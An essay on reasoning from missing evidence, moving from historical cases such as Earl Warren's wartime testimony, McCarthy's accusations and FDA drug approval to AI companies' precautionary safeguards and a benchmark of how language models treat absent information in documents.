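After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, ships listened for about a month for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. In April 2011, underwater vehicles with sonar found the wreck in an area the ships had already covered. Investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, but it still gave no signal. More listening would not have helped. The statistician Lawrence Stone and colleagues, who had advised the investigators on where to look, had also mapped the wreck's likely location on the assumption that neither beacon had worked. The wreck lay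 close to the most likely area on that map.

### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

People can also make the reverse error and treat a lack of evidence as proof of a plot. The best-known example is from February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee in San Francisco that Japanese Americans should be removed from the coast.

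The transcript *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* records Warren's complaint that many people took the lack of sabotage to mean that the enemy had planned none. He called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that a fifth column, a network of secret enemy supporters, was waiting to strike on a chosen date. He agreed with the chairman's suggestion that saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now".

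General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, had used similar reasoning a week earlier. He called the lack of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would occur.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that even if a fifth column might delay its sabotage, a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there is no fifth column. Even if a fifth column were certain to stay hidden, a lack of sabotage would only be as likely with one as without one. Seeing no sabotage would then leave the probability of a fifth column unchanged, as with the friend who covers up every track.

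Sabotage and its absence also can't both make a conspiracy more probable. Let H be the conspiracy and S be sabotage. Then:

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | no S) × P(no S)

The present probability of H is therefore a weighted average of what it would be after sabotage and after no sabotage, so it can't be lower than both. Suppose someone thinks a conspiracy is 40% likely, and expects to raise this to 60% if there is sabotage and to 50% if there isn't. They already know they will end up at 50% or more, so they have no reason to say 40% now.

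It is less clear that Warren made this mistake. He told the committee that occasional sabotage would have put Californians on the alert, so a real fifth column could not have succeeded later. On that view, some sabotage would have made a large, coordinated attack less likely. One reader's comment on the essay takes it as obvious that he would have treated an act of sabotage as further evidence against Japanese Americans, which is plausible but isn't what he argued.

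### What a defender of Warren could say

Another reader of the essay offers Warren a better defence by separating three possibilities. There might be no saboteurs, a few acting on their own, or a disciplined organisation waiting for a signal. Silence counts heavily against saboteurs acting on their own, so it can make both of the other possibilities more likely. With some invented figures:

| | Before | Chance of no sabotage so far | After |
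|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 20% | 100% | 35% |
| Saboteurs acting alone | 50% | 20% | 18% |
| An organisation waiting for a signal | 30% | 90% | 47% |

The silence raises the probability of a waiting organisation from 30% to 47%, so a person who began with these figures could reasonably find it ominous. But it also lowers the probability that there are saboteurs of any kind from 80% to 65%.

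This defence works only if the starting probability of danger is high. If someone starts with a 90% probability that there are no saboteurs, 8% that there are a few acting alone and 2% that there is an organisation, the absence of sabotage lowers the probability of an organisation to 1.9%. Warren therefore needed other evidence, and he offered maps of Japanese-owned and Japanese-occupied land near airfields, factories and power lines. He admitted that many of the owners and occupiers were there by "mere coincidence", but claimed that others were not.

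*Personal Justice Denied* (1982), the report of a federal commission, describes the better-informed estimates that the government had from its intelligence sources at the time. Curtis Munson, who investigated for President Roosevelt, expected some sabotage, mostly by agents whom Japan would send in. Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence thought that about 3% of Japanese Americans and Japanese residents might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them individually. None of the main intelligence sources recommended removing everybody.

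Another comment on the essay suggests that officials had secret evidence, such as decoded Japanese messages, that nobody would have mentioned at a public hearing. If so, that evidence might have justified a higher estimate, but the lack of sabotage would not have been the reason for it. Warren did not claim to have such evidence. He told the committee that local officers did not know the pattern of the enemy's plans, because they had to pass whatever they learned to the FBI.

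People could already check one prediction of Warren's theory. If saboteurs were waiting for an attack, some should have acted when Japan attacked Hawaii, where more than a third of the population had Japanese ancestry. None did. Munson pointed this out after Pearl Harbor, writing that "an attack is the proof of the pudding". Warren could have replied that Japan had kept its plans secret even from its supporters, but such secrecy would also have made a coordinated uprising in California less likely. He spoke of an "invisible deadline" without giving a date, so no week without sabotage could count against his theory.

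In the same testimony, Warren drew another conclusion from silence. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese person had ever given them information about subversive activity or disloyalty. All of them said no, which he found "almost unbelievable". But his own account of the rules suggests an innocent explanation, since anyone who knew that the FBI handled these matters would have had little reason to go to a sheriff. Ringle had a network of informants among American-born Japanese, and reported that many of their leaders had volunteered valuable information to federal agencies, rather than to the local officials Warren had asked.

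A congressman asked Warren whether there was any way to tell if a particular Japanese American was loyal, and Warren said there was not. If he was right, the lack of proof of loyalty was not evidence of disloyalty, because loyal people could not have provided proof either.

The government removed more than 100,000 people from the West Coast. VQR's *The Unacknowledged Lesson* (1979), an essay by one of Warren's former law clerks, quotes the memoirs Warren wrote near the end of his life. In them, he said he deeply regretted his testimony and that it had been wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty".

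## Who must prove what, and how to act while evidence is lacking

Earl Warren and the officials he advised had to choose a policy before anyone could prove whether a fifth column existed. People who have to act while evidence is missing must often decide both what to believe and what to do in case they are wrong.

### The possibly loaded gun

Walton's example, which he first used in 1985, is a gun at a firing range. If you don't know that the gun is unloaded, he wrote, "it may be prudent to provisionally assume that it is loaded". Nobody disputes the advice, but Walton also counted it as a reasonable argument from ignorance. That would make it an argument that the gun is loaded because nobody knows that it isn't.

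Hinton objects that we infer only that the gun *might* be loaded, not that it is, and act accordingly. He compares this to roulette, where it would be foolish to bet everything you own on black, although black is almost as likely to win as to lose. Hinton adds that even when he remembers taking all the bullets out of a gun and believes it is empty, he still treats it as loaded and doesn't point it at anyone.

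The example doesn't fit Walton's own scheme either. The expectation premise would have to be that if the gun were unloaded, we would know. But a loaded gun and an unloaded one look the same from a distance. The premise could be true at a shooting range where everyone puts a bright plastic flag in the chamber of an unloaded gun. A missing flag would then be evidence that the gun is loaded, and drawing that conclusion would be an ordinary argument from ignorance.

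Walton meant his schemes mainly for choosing a course of action, so he could reply that to "infer" that the gun is loaded is just to commit yourself to treating it as loaded. Hinton accepts that this makes Walton's position consistent, but finds it odd to call an action an inference. Walton could also point out that the lack of evidence is itself the reason for being careful, whereas in most defeasible reasoning we rely on the evidence we have and merely admit that it is incomplete.

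Walton's best reply to Hinton may be to return to his own wording of 1985, because someone who provisionally assumes that a gun is loaded need not believe that it is. Hinton's objection applies to the 1996 version, in which Walton wrote that "you infer that it is loaded".

One way to separate a belief from a precaution is to ask what the person would bet on. Someone who keeps a gun pointed at the floor in case it is loaded might still bet ten pounds that it is empty.

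### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule for such decisions is to take a precaution when:

probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gun is loaded, and that carelessly waving a loaded gun around has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. The probability of a death is then 1 in 100,000. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, roughly as the British government does when it plans road safety, the expected harm is £20. Pointing the gun at the floor takes perhaps ten pence worth of effort, so it is well worth doing.

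The precaution would still be worth taking if the chance that the gun was loaded were only 1 in 10,000, so Hinton is right to be careful with a gun he remembers emptying. But the calculation is not evidence that the gun is loaded, and the chance is still 1%. The calculation also doesn't justify every precaution. Closing the range for the day would cost £3,000, far more than the £20 of expected harm it would avoid.

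Wagemans points out in *Conceptualizing fallacies* that it would also be very easy to check whether the gun is loaded. We learn something by opening it, which takes a few seconds, but not by taking a precaution.

The gun is an easy case because being careful has almost no downside. Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022) discuss a harder one from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when policy-makers in the Netherlands and elsewhere relied on the lack of evidence that the virus spread to children up to the age of 12. Dutch primary schools began to reopen in May 2020. If they had stayed closed, children would have missed more months of lessons, but opening them risked spreading the disease. Since both choices could do serious harm, officials could not simply follow "better safe than sorry" and had to estimate the harm from each.

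The rule also fails when the harm is unlimited. Hinton compares the gun to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because going to hell would be so much worse than anything we lose by believing. If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any finite sacrifice to avoid it. The same reasoning would also justify not believing, in case there is a god who punishes believers. So the rule is useful only when we can put rough limits on both the probability and the harm, and a lack of evidence alone does not provide those limits.

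### Why an acquittal need not assert innocence

A criminal court also has to act without certainty. The presumption of innocence places the burden of proof on the prosecution, which in English and American courts must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If it fails, the court acquits.

We can roughly estimate how strong the proof should be by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this literally, convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so a jury should convict only if the odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Courts have generally avoided giving a number, but under any standard this high, a juror who thinks the accused is 80% likely to be guilty has to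 vote to acquit, and can still believe that the accused probably did it.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst therefore deny that an acquittal involves an argument from ignorance in their sense. As Wagemans reports, they think the court concludes only that nobody has proved the accused guilty. A newspaper that reported the verdict as proof of innocence would be presenting a weak conclusion as a strong one. Tuzet (2015) describes doing this, or the reverse, as an inductive fallacy.

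A court can later reach the opposite result without contradicting the acquittal. In 1995 a jury in Los Angeles acquitted the former American football player O. J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ron Goldman. In 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the deaths. The second jury heard some new evidence, including Simpson's own testimony, but it also had to find only that he was more likely than not responsible.

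Wreen considers whether a legal system could avoid choosing a side by presuming both innocence and guilt, and imagines a trial in which neither side presents any evidence. The defence would claim victory because nobody had proved guilt, and the prosecution would claim it because nobody had proved innocence. The court has to reach a verdict, so one side must lose when evidence is lacking.

There are good reasons for the prosecution to bear the burden of proof in a criminal trial. One is the harm of punishing an innocent person. Another is that the state has police officers who can search houses and question witnesses, while an innocent person who spent the evening at home alone may have no way of proving it.

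### Nothing in the files

Senator Joseph McCarthy put the burden of proof on the people he accused. The best-known example comes from a speech to the Senate in February 1950. According to Walton, quoted in the reference page *Argument from Ignorance*, McCarthy had a list of 81 case histories of people he claimed were Communists working for the State Department. Asked about the fortieth case, he said he had little information, except that "there is nothing in the files to disprove his Communist connections". The Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* uses the remark as an example of the fallacy.

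McCarthy's remark gives no reason to suspect the person. Personnel files rarely contain anything that would disprove Communist connections, because hardly anyone collects such evidence about loyal employees. The file would probably look the same whether or not the person was a Communist, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. He could have said the same about almost anyone in the department.

He could have replied that a Communist in the State Department would be so dangerous that the government couldn't wait for proof. This is the gun argument again, but here the precaution does great harm to people other than those taking it. If one in every thousand employees with nothing in their files were disloyal, dismissing them all would put 999 loyal people out of work for each disloyal one. Wagemans asks whose losses count, and the obvious answer is everybody's, including those of the accused.

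The government's rules for its employees became more like McCarthy's approach. Under an order that President Truman signed in 1947, officials could dismiss someone if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person was disloyal. In 1951 Truman changed the standard to reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty. In 1953 President Eisenhower required that employing someone be "clearly consistent" with national security. An employee officials knew very little about was fairly safe under the first rule but could be dismissed under the third, even if no one had found new evidence.

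### When the maker has to show that a product is safe

Putting the burden of proof on the person who wants to act can be reasonable, as it is with new medicines. In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained the poison diethylene glycol. The company had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but had not tested whether the liquid was toxic, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

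In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA could refuse the drug if the tests were inadequate or did not show that it was safe, without having to show that it was dangerous.

In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more. At the time she had no evidence that the drug harmed unborn babies. Doctors in Germany and Australia reported the link late in 1961, and the drug is thought to have caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide. If Kelsey had needed to prove harm to withhold approval, the company could have been selling the drug throughout the United States before those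 reports appeared.

The 1938 law still let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, so Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete to keep the period from running out. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required them to show that their drugs worked.

American law treats dietary supplements differently. A 1994 law puts the burden on the government to prove in court that a supplement is unsafe. In 1997 the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, but did not ban it until 2004. A new supplement might therefore be allowed on sale when a new drug with equally little evidence of harm would not.

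The stricter rule can also harm patients, because they have to wait for a drug to be tested. For people dying of AIDS in the 1980s, waiting could be more dangerous than taking an inadequately tested drug. After years of protests by patients and activists, the FDA introduced a procedure in 1992 for approving drugs for serious diseases based on earlier signs that they worked. Companies still had the burden of proof, but they needed less evidence at first.

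### Whether these cases are arguments from ignorance

Hinton considers the gun example "merely a principle of precaution" rather than an argument from ignorance, because it does not try to persuade anyone that something is true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* disagrees and counts some arguments based on ignorance as good even when the expectation premise need not hold.

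Walton once wrote that presumptive reasoning and the argument from ignorance are hard to tell apart because they are so entangled. Bodlović (2019), in *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance*, argues that they are usually quite different.

In Bodlović's example, two tourists, Smith and Jones, ask a stranger the way to the city centre. She seems to be a local and nothing about her is suspicious, so they follow her directions. A few minutes later, Jones asks why they are so sure she was right. Smith doesn't have to answer until Jones offers a reason for doubt, such as that they seem to be walking towards the suburbs. Until then, he can presume that the directions are correct.

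Smith accepts the directions because a local person gave them and because he has no evidence against them. The second reason makes this look like an argument from ignorance, but the first is a positive reason to accept them. Bodlović argues that this kind of presumption is open to more kinds of defeater than an argument from ignorance is, and that it gives the two sides different duties. If Smith had argued that a road must be open because they had seen no sign saying it was closed, Jones could fairly have asked whether anyone would have put up a sign.

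However, Bodlović deliberately leaves out what he calls practical presumptions. Following the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and David Godden, he says we make these when the evidence does not settle a question, we have to decide anyway, and acting on one answer is better justified in practice. The gun example fits this description well. Bodlović concludes that Walton's view is unsupported or, at best, true only of practical cases. Walton could accept that and still keep the gun and the presumption of innocence as examples.

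The Leiden paper seems right that such arguments can be good without an expectation premise, and Hinton seems right that they do not show what is true. These positions are compatible if the conclusion is about how to act. We need evidence to conclude that the gun is loaded or that the accused did not do it, but the decision to treat the gun as loaded or to acquit the accused can depend instead on how harmful a mistake would be and who has the burden of proof. If we use one name for both kinds of argument, someone may defend a decision about how to act and then assert the factual claim.

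### How AI companies have placed the burden

AI companies face a similar choice when they can't tell whether a new model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed the stricter safeguards, but "could not rule out" that it did.

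The danger was that a model might significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the stricter safeguards if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. If the tests were inconclusive, the company treated the model as dangerous. Anthropic also described its decision as a voluntary precaution, because the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

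Some models met this burden. Anthropic had concluded that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to be released with ordinary safeguards. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, which is less capable than Opus 4, was not close to the threshold either. For Opus 4, it said it had ruled out the need for even stricter protections.

The safeguards included separate AI models that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic expected the monitoring to need moderately more computing and to block some legitimate requests. It said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so new evidence could overturn the presumption.

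OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run computer programs for its user. OpenAI's policy required special safeguards for any model with "High" biological capability, meaning one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this but would treat it as High anyway.

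The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, an outside organisation, gave the agent ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent scored below the typical expert on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Specialists who tried it thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical laboratory skills, and that some of its errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

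Another of OpenAI's reasons was that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and each new one was only a little better than the last. If the company had asked each time whether a small improvement was enough to make the model dangerous, it might have kept answering no until a model was well past the threshold.

OpenAI was less cautious about hacking. It judged the agent to be below the High threshold for cybersecurity because the agent did about as well as o3, although it warned that these results, too, probably understated what the agent could do. So a lack of proof led to stricter safeguards only when other evidence suggested that a model was close to the threshold.

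OpenAI took the same approach with its next main model, gpt-5-thinking, which it released in August 2025 as part of GPT-5. It treated the model as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose OpenAI model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### Is the company being asked for an impossible proof?

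The main argument for placing the burden on the company is that proof of danger could come too late. The clearest evidence that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would be a novice who had made one with its help. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) admitted that the company could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent had this ability, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence, and called this kind of precaution essential. Placing the burden on the company also makes sense because, like a drug maker, it has the product and can test it before anyone else.

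We can apply the precaution rule here if we count only the harm that safeguards prevent. Pointing a gun at the floor removes almost all of the danger, but an AI company's safeguards might stop only some misuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold and that, if it has, releasing it without safeguards adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $10 million a year, and safeguards that prevent half of it are worth up to $5 million a year.

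These figures are invented, and different ones could easily change the answer. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, the same safeguards would be worth up to $50 million a year. But the calculation shows why a company does not need to think a model is *probably* dangerous before adding safeguards.

One objection is that no company can prove its model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI says its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better instructions, more training or more time might bring out abilities the testers missed. If any remaining doubt counted as "cannot rule out", every model would need the strictest safeguards forever, and testing would be pointless. The accused man on McCarthy's list was in a similar position, because no evidence was likely to clear him.

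Anthropic's rule did not go that far. It required a model to be *sufficiently* far below the threshold, and Sonnet 3.7 passed. A model that fails tasks much easier than the dangerous one can meet this standard even though nobody has tested every possible way of using it. Similarly, the law requires drug companies to provide adequate tests, not proof that a drug will never hurt anyone. The standard will be harder for more capable models to meet, which is reasonable if they are more likely to be dangerous.

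The objection also matters less when failing to meet the burden of proof has mild consequences. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both went on sale. Most users lost little, though the models might sometimes have refused to answer a biologist's legitimate question. Anthropic tried to reduce such refusals by letting approved organisations apply for exemptions. If a company had to withhold every model it could not prove harmless, the losses would be much greater, and it would need a stronger reason to think a model was dangerous.

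A more serious problem is that the company itself decides whether it has met its burden. A jury decides this for a prosecutor, and the FDA decides it for a drug maker. Anthropic and OpenAI listened to outside testers, but each company set its own threshold and made the final decision about its own model, and no regulator had to approve either release. This may not matter much when adequate safeguards are ready, because the company can then release the model whether or not it has ruled out the danger. If they were not ready, the same rule would require the company to delay the release unless it had ruled out the danger, which would give it a strong financial reason to decide that it had.

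## Mistakes people and language models make with missing evidence

When people read that nobody has found any side effects of a drug, few estimate how likely it is that side effects would have been found if they existed. Most go by how convincing the claim sounds. Psychologists have tested whether these impressions respond to the factors that should affect them, and researchers have begun to give similar tests to language models.

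### What makes missing evidence convincing

"Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" sounds absurd, but "this drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" can sound sensible. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same kind can be good.

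In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) tested how convincing people find arguments from missing evidence. They used short dialogues in which one character tries to convince another of something, such as that a drug has no side effects. The speaker cited either one study or fifty, the listener began with a weaker or a stronger belief, and the conclusion was either positive (the drug has side effects) or negative (it has none). The researchers report that all three factors affected people's judgements as Bayes' theorem predicts. Fifty studies were more convincing than one, and positive arguments were more convincing than negative ones.

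A negative argument is usually weaker than a positive one. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5% of safe ones. The drug is 93% likely to be toxic if the test is positive, but only 76% likely to be safe if it is negative. With a starting probability of 50%, the positive argument is stronger whenever a useful test gives fewer false alarms than misses. Hahn and colleagues think many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition.

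A test that missed 5% of toxic drugs and gave false alarms for 30% of safe ones would reverse the two figures. A kitchen smoke alarm is similar, since its silence is stronger evidence than its ringing. The starting probability matters too. If only 10% of such drugs are toxic, a drug that tests negative on the first test has a 97% probability of being safe, and one that tests positive has a 61% probability of being toxic. Hahn and colleagues measure an argument's strength by how probable its conclusion ends up, and by that measure the negative argument is now stronger. But the probability of safety was already 90% before the test, and the positive result changed the odds far more than the negative one did.

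### Follow-up experiments

The difference between fifty studies and one is obvious, so Hahn and colleagues tested subtler changes with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. The new dialogues were about privatising public transport, cloning, environmental law and how children learn language. The evidence came from either a reliable source, such as a research body, or a poor one, such as passers-by interviewed on television. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be.

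Reliable sources averaged 5.58 and poor ones 3.21. The other effects were statistically significant but tiny. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while the average was 4.47 for a listener who was "fairly convinced" and 4.32 for one who "sort of believed". The negative dialogues also seem to have quoted people who said, for example, that privatisation was *not* beneficial, which is testimony against a claim rather than a lack of evidence for it.

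A second experiment, with 72 students, used arguments closer to the one about ghosts, including arguments that something is so because a source does not deny it. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic whose organiser reports that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". We learn almost nothing about Smith from this if nobody has replied to the invitation, but if everybody has replied, he is coming. In between, our confidence should grow with the number of replies, so a body of records can be closed to different degrees.

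The students judged arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a railway timetable and a newspaper archive. In the library example, they gave 6.2 out of 10 to the conclusion that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not mark it as absent, but only 4.0 to the conclusion that it was absent because the catalogue did not mark it as present. They rated the negative conclusion higher for the hospital notes and the railway timetable, and there was no significant difference for the newspaper archive. An argument from ignorance with a positive conclusion can be reasonable, as it was for Hinton's students who had heard nothing about a cancelled class.

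Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, say the argument for ghosts is weak because we doubt anyone's ability to detect ghosts and think them very unlikely to begin with. Hahn and colleagues add that "shifting the burden of proof" is only a label for arguments that are weak for such reasons. That goes too far. When Hanson was asked to support his view about Mars, he only challenged Johnson to refute it. He was dodging a fair question, however likely his view was.

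*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extended the experiments to circular and slippery-slope arguments. But people's ratings can move in the right direction without their ending up with the right amount of confidence, so a stricter test is whether a model can predict the ratings themselves. Hahn and others ran this test in a study of people who are "damned by faint praise". If a referee writes only that James is punctual and polite, readers may think less of James, because they expect a referee to mention anything better. A version of Bayes' theorem that allowed for this expectation fitted the ratings well, even though the researchers had not adjusted any of its numbers to improve the fit.

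### What 879 members of the public accepted

The Cardiff experiments used students and staff at one university. *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015) reports the main results of the much larger survey that included the question about a food additive. The survey's participants, who were aged 18 to 65 and came from varied backgrounds, each read eight short passages about public health, four on real topics and four on invented ones. The passages differed in whether the records were complete and whether someone had searched them thoroughly.

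In one, several thousand people of different ages had tried a new asthma drug in clinical trials. An expert committee reviewed all the results and found no evidence that the drug was unsafe. Respondents then answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to the question of whether the drug was safe. The questionnaire also included simple comprehension questions to hide that it was testing reasoning. The table shows how many people accepted the conclusion suggested by each "no evidence" statement.

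| Records and search | Invented topic | Real topic |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records, thorough search | 68% (asthma drug) | 71% (scrapie) |
| Complete records, limited search | 33% (food additive) | 18% (genetically modified food) |
| Incomplete records, thorough search | 17% (food poisoning) | 25% (swine flu vaccine) |
| Incomplete records, limited search | 10% (factory waste) | 20% (BSE) |

People noticed when a condition was not met. One man compared BSE with asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after someone breathes in asbestos, and asked how anyone could yet know how long a human form of BSE would take to develop. Others objected that the scientist who vouched for the food additive had not read most of the research on it.

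Cummings thinks that people gave too much weight to whatever was wrong with a passage, and suggests that double negatives confused them. In other experiments, people draw a *modus tollens* inference correctly about 75% of the time, but only 40% to 50% of the time when they have to get from "not unsafe" to "safe". Double negatives can't be the main explanation here, because the asthma passage contained the same one and 68% of people accepted its conclusion.

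A better explanation is that one serious fault really is enough to ruin the argument. A search finds evidence of harm only if the evidence is in the records and the searcher notices it, so the probability of detection is the product of those two chances. If each is 90%, the probability of detection is 81%. It drops to 18% if one chance falls to 20%, and to 4% if both do. The first fault lowers it by 63 percentage points and the second by only 14. Acceptance rates in the survey also fell sharply with one fault and changed much less with a second.

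The survey used only one real and one invented topic for each combination, so some people may have rejected the claim about genetically modified food because they already distrusted such food. That might be why this claim did slightly worse than the one about BSE, which had both faults. The rejections also seem to combine "no" with "don't know", although thinking the asthma drug is dangerous is different from wanting more evidence.

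### The same problem for language models

People now often ask language models whether something appears in a set of documents. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when the answer should be "no" and when it should be "unknown". Earlier tests measured related abilities, such as finding what someone has left out of a text (AbsenceBench) and declining to answer questions when appropriate (AbstentionBench). But these tests do not keep the question and the facts the same while changing only how much the source covers.

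One question in a new test, CROWN-QA, is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model sees three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version, the titles come from the "master index" of the conference papers, so the correct answer is no. In the other, they come from the "highlights digest", which would leave out most papers, so the correct answer is unknown.

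Min and colleagues generated 2,500 such pairs, or 5,000 examples, about student records, grant rules, medical contraindications, laws and policies, and catalogues. The second source is partial in half of the pairs and complete but too narrow in the rest, such as a full index of a conference's main track when the question is about every track.

A model can make two kinds of error. It can answer "no" when the source does not cover the question, which Min and colleagues call over-closure, or answer "unknown" when the source does cover it, which they call under-closure. Counting both matters because a model that always answered "unknown" would never make an over-closure error but would be useless.

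The table gives results for three of the seven prompts tested. The plain prompt asks only whether the absence justifies a negative answer. The second explains the rules and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The third gives the same rules but doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if in doubt.

| Model and prompt | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both versions right |
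|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 37% | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rules and reasoning | 28% | 4% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rules and caution | 13% | 31% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 41% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rules and reasoning | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rules and caution | 12% | 22% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 76% | 1% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rules and reasoning | 25% | 5% | 71% |
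| Gemma-4-12B, rules and caution | 31% | 7% | 62% |

With the plain prompt, all three models made the first error more often than the second. Gemma answered "no" to almost everything and got both versions right slightly less often than the 25% expected from random guessing.

Min and colleagues tested only small models, so the error rates should not be applied to the much more capable models available in late 2026.

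### Why better prompts only partly helped

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly moves errors from one kind to the other. For example, compared with the rules alone, the instruction to be cautious cut Qwen's over-closure from 27% to 13% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 31%. Asking Qwen to check its first answer lowered over-closure further, to 9%, and raised under-closure to 42%. The same request made Gemma answer "no" more often.

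The conclusion is a little too negative about step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the plain prompt, rules and reasoning together reduced both over-closure and needless unknowns for Qwen and Haiku. For Gemma, they greatly reduced over-closure but led to a few more needless unknowns.

But even these prompts failed when the only clue to whether a source was complete was a name such as "highlights digest" or "briefing summary". No prompt got any model above 18% on those pairs, usually because the models treated the partial source as complete. When the text stated outright that a list was complete or partial, rules and reasoning let every model get at least 95% of the pairs right.

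To find where the models went wrong, another prompt asked each one to write down what the question covered, then what the source covered, and then whether the source was sufficient. Among the wrong answers, the first mistake was most often in the description of the source, in 45% of cases for Haiku, 50% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma. Telling a model to be careful makes it answer "unknown" more readily, but doesn't help if it has misunderstood what a digest is.

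Some of these errors may be debatable. Min and colleagues based the correct answers on how they had built the examples, and checked a sample by hand. They did not test the questions on ordinary readers, some of whom might also miss the difference between a "definitive index" and an "activity feed".

### Real documents

Invented examples can be unrealistic, so Min and colleagues also made 533 sets of three examples from real conference proceedings and American drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives the whole section, one subsection about blood pressure, or the label's opening highlights, which carry a notice that they do not include everything a user needs to know. None of the three texts contains the phrase, but only the whole section justifies answering no.

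With rules and step-by-step reasoning, the models answered correctly at least 85% of the time for each kind of drug label extract. They did much worse on the proceedings when they saw only some of the titles from the two relevant collections and had only implicit signs that the list was partial. Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in 67% of these cases, Haiku in 28% and Gemma in 3%. When they saw every title from only one of the two collections, all three were right more than 93% of the time.

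The results also varied in hard-to-predict ways. When Qwen was given the rules but not asked to reason, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, even when it had both complete lists. With the same prompt, Haiku accepted nearly all the complete lists but also 97% of the partial ones.

### Checking an intuition or a model's answer

In the survey, people more often doubted too much than too little. About 30% rejected the two well-supported claims, while 10% to 20% accepted the two worst. The models with a plain prompt tended to doubt too little. The two tests are too different to compare their figures directly, but they suggest that people who feel that "no evidence" never proves anything should ask what more the investigators could reasonably have done, while people who get a confident "no" from a model should ask what it searched.

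How much to trust that "no" depends on the sources as well as the model. With the plain prompt, Haiku answered no for 88% of the sources that covered the question and 41% of those that didn't. If half of a user's sources cover their questions, 68% of Haiku's negative answers will be justified. If only one in five does, 35% will be. Rules and reasoning would raise the 68% to 88% and the 35% to 65%.

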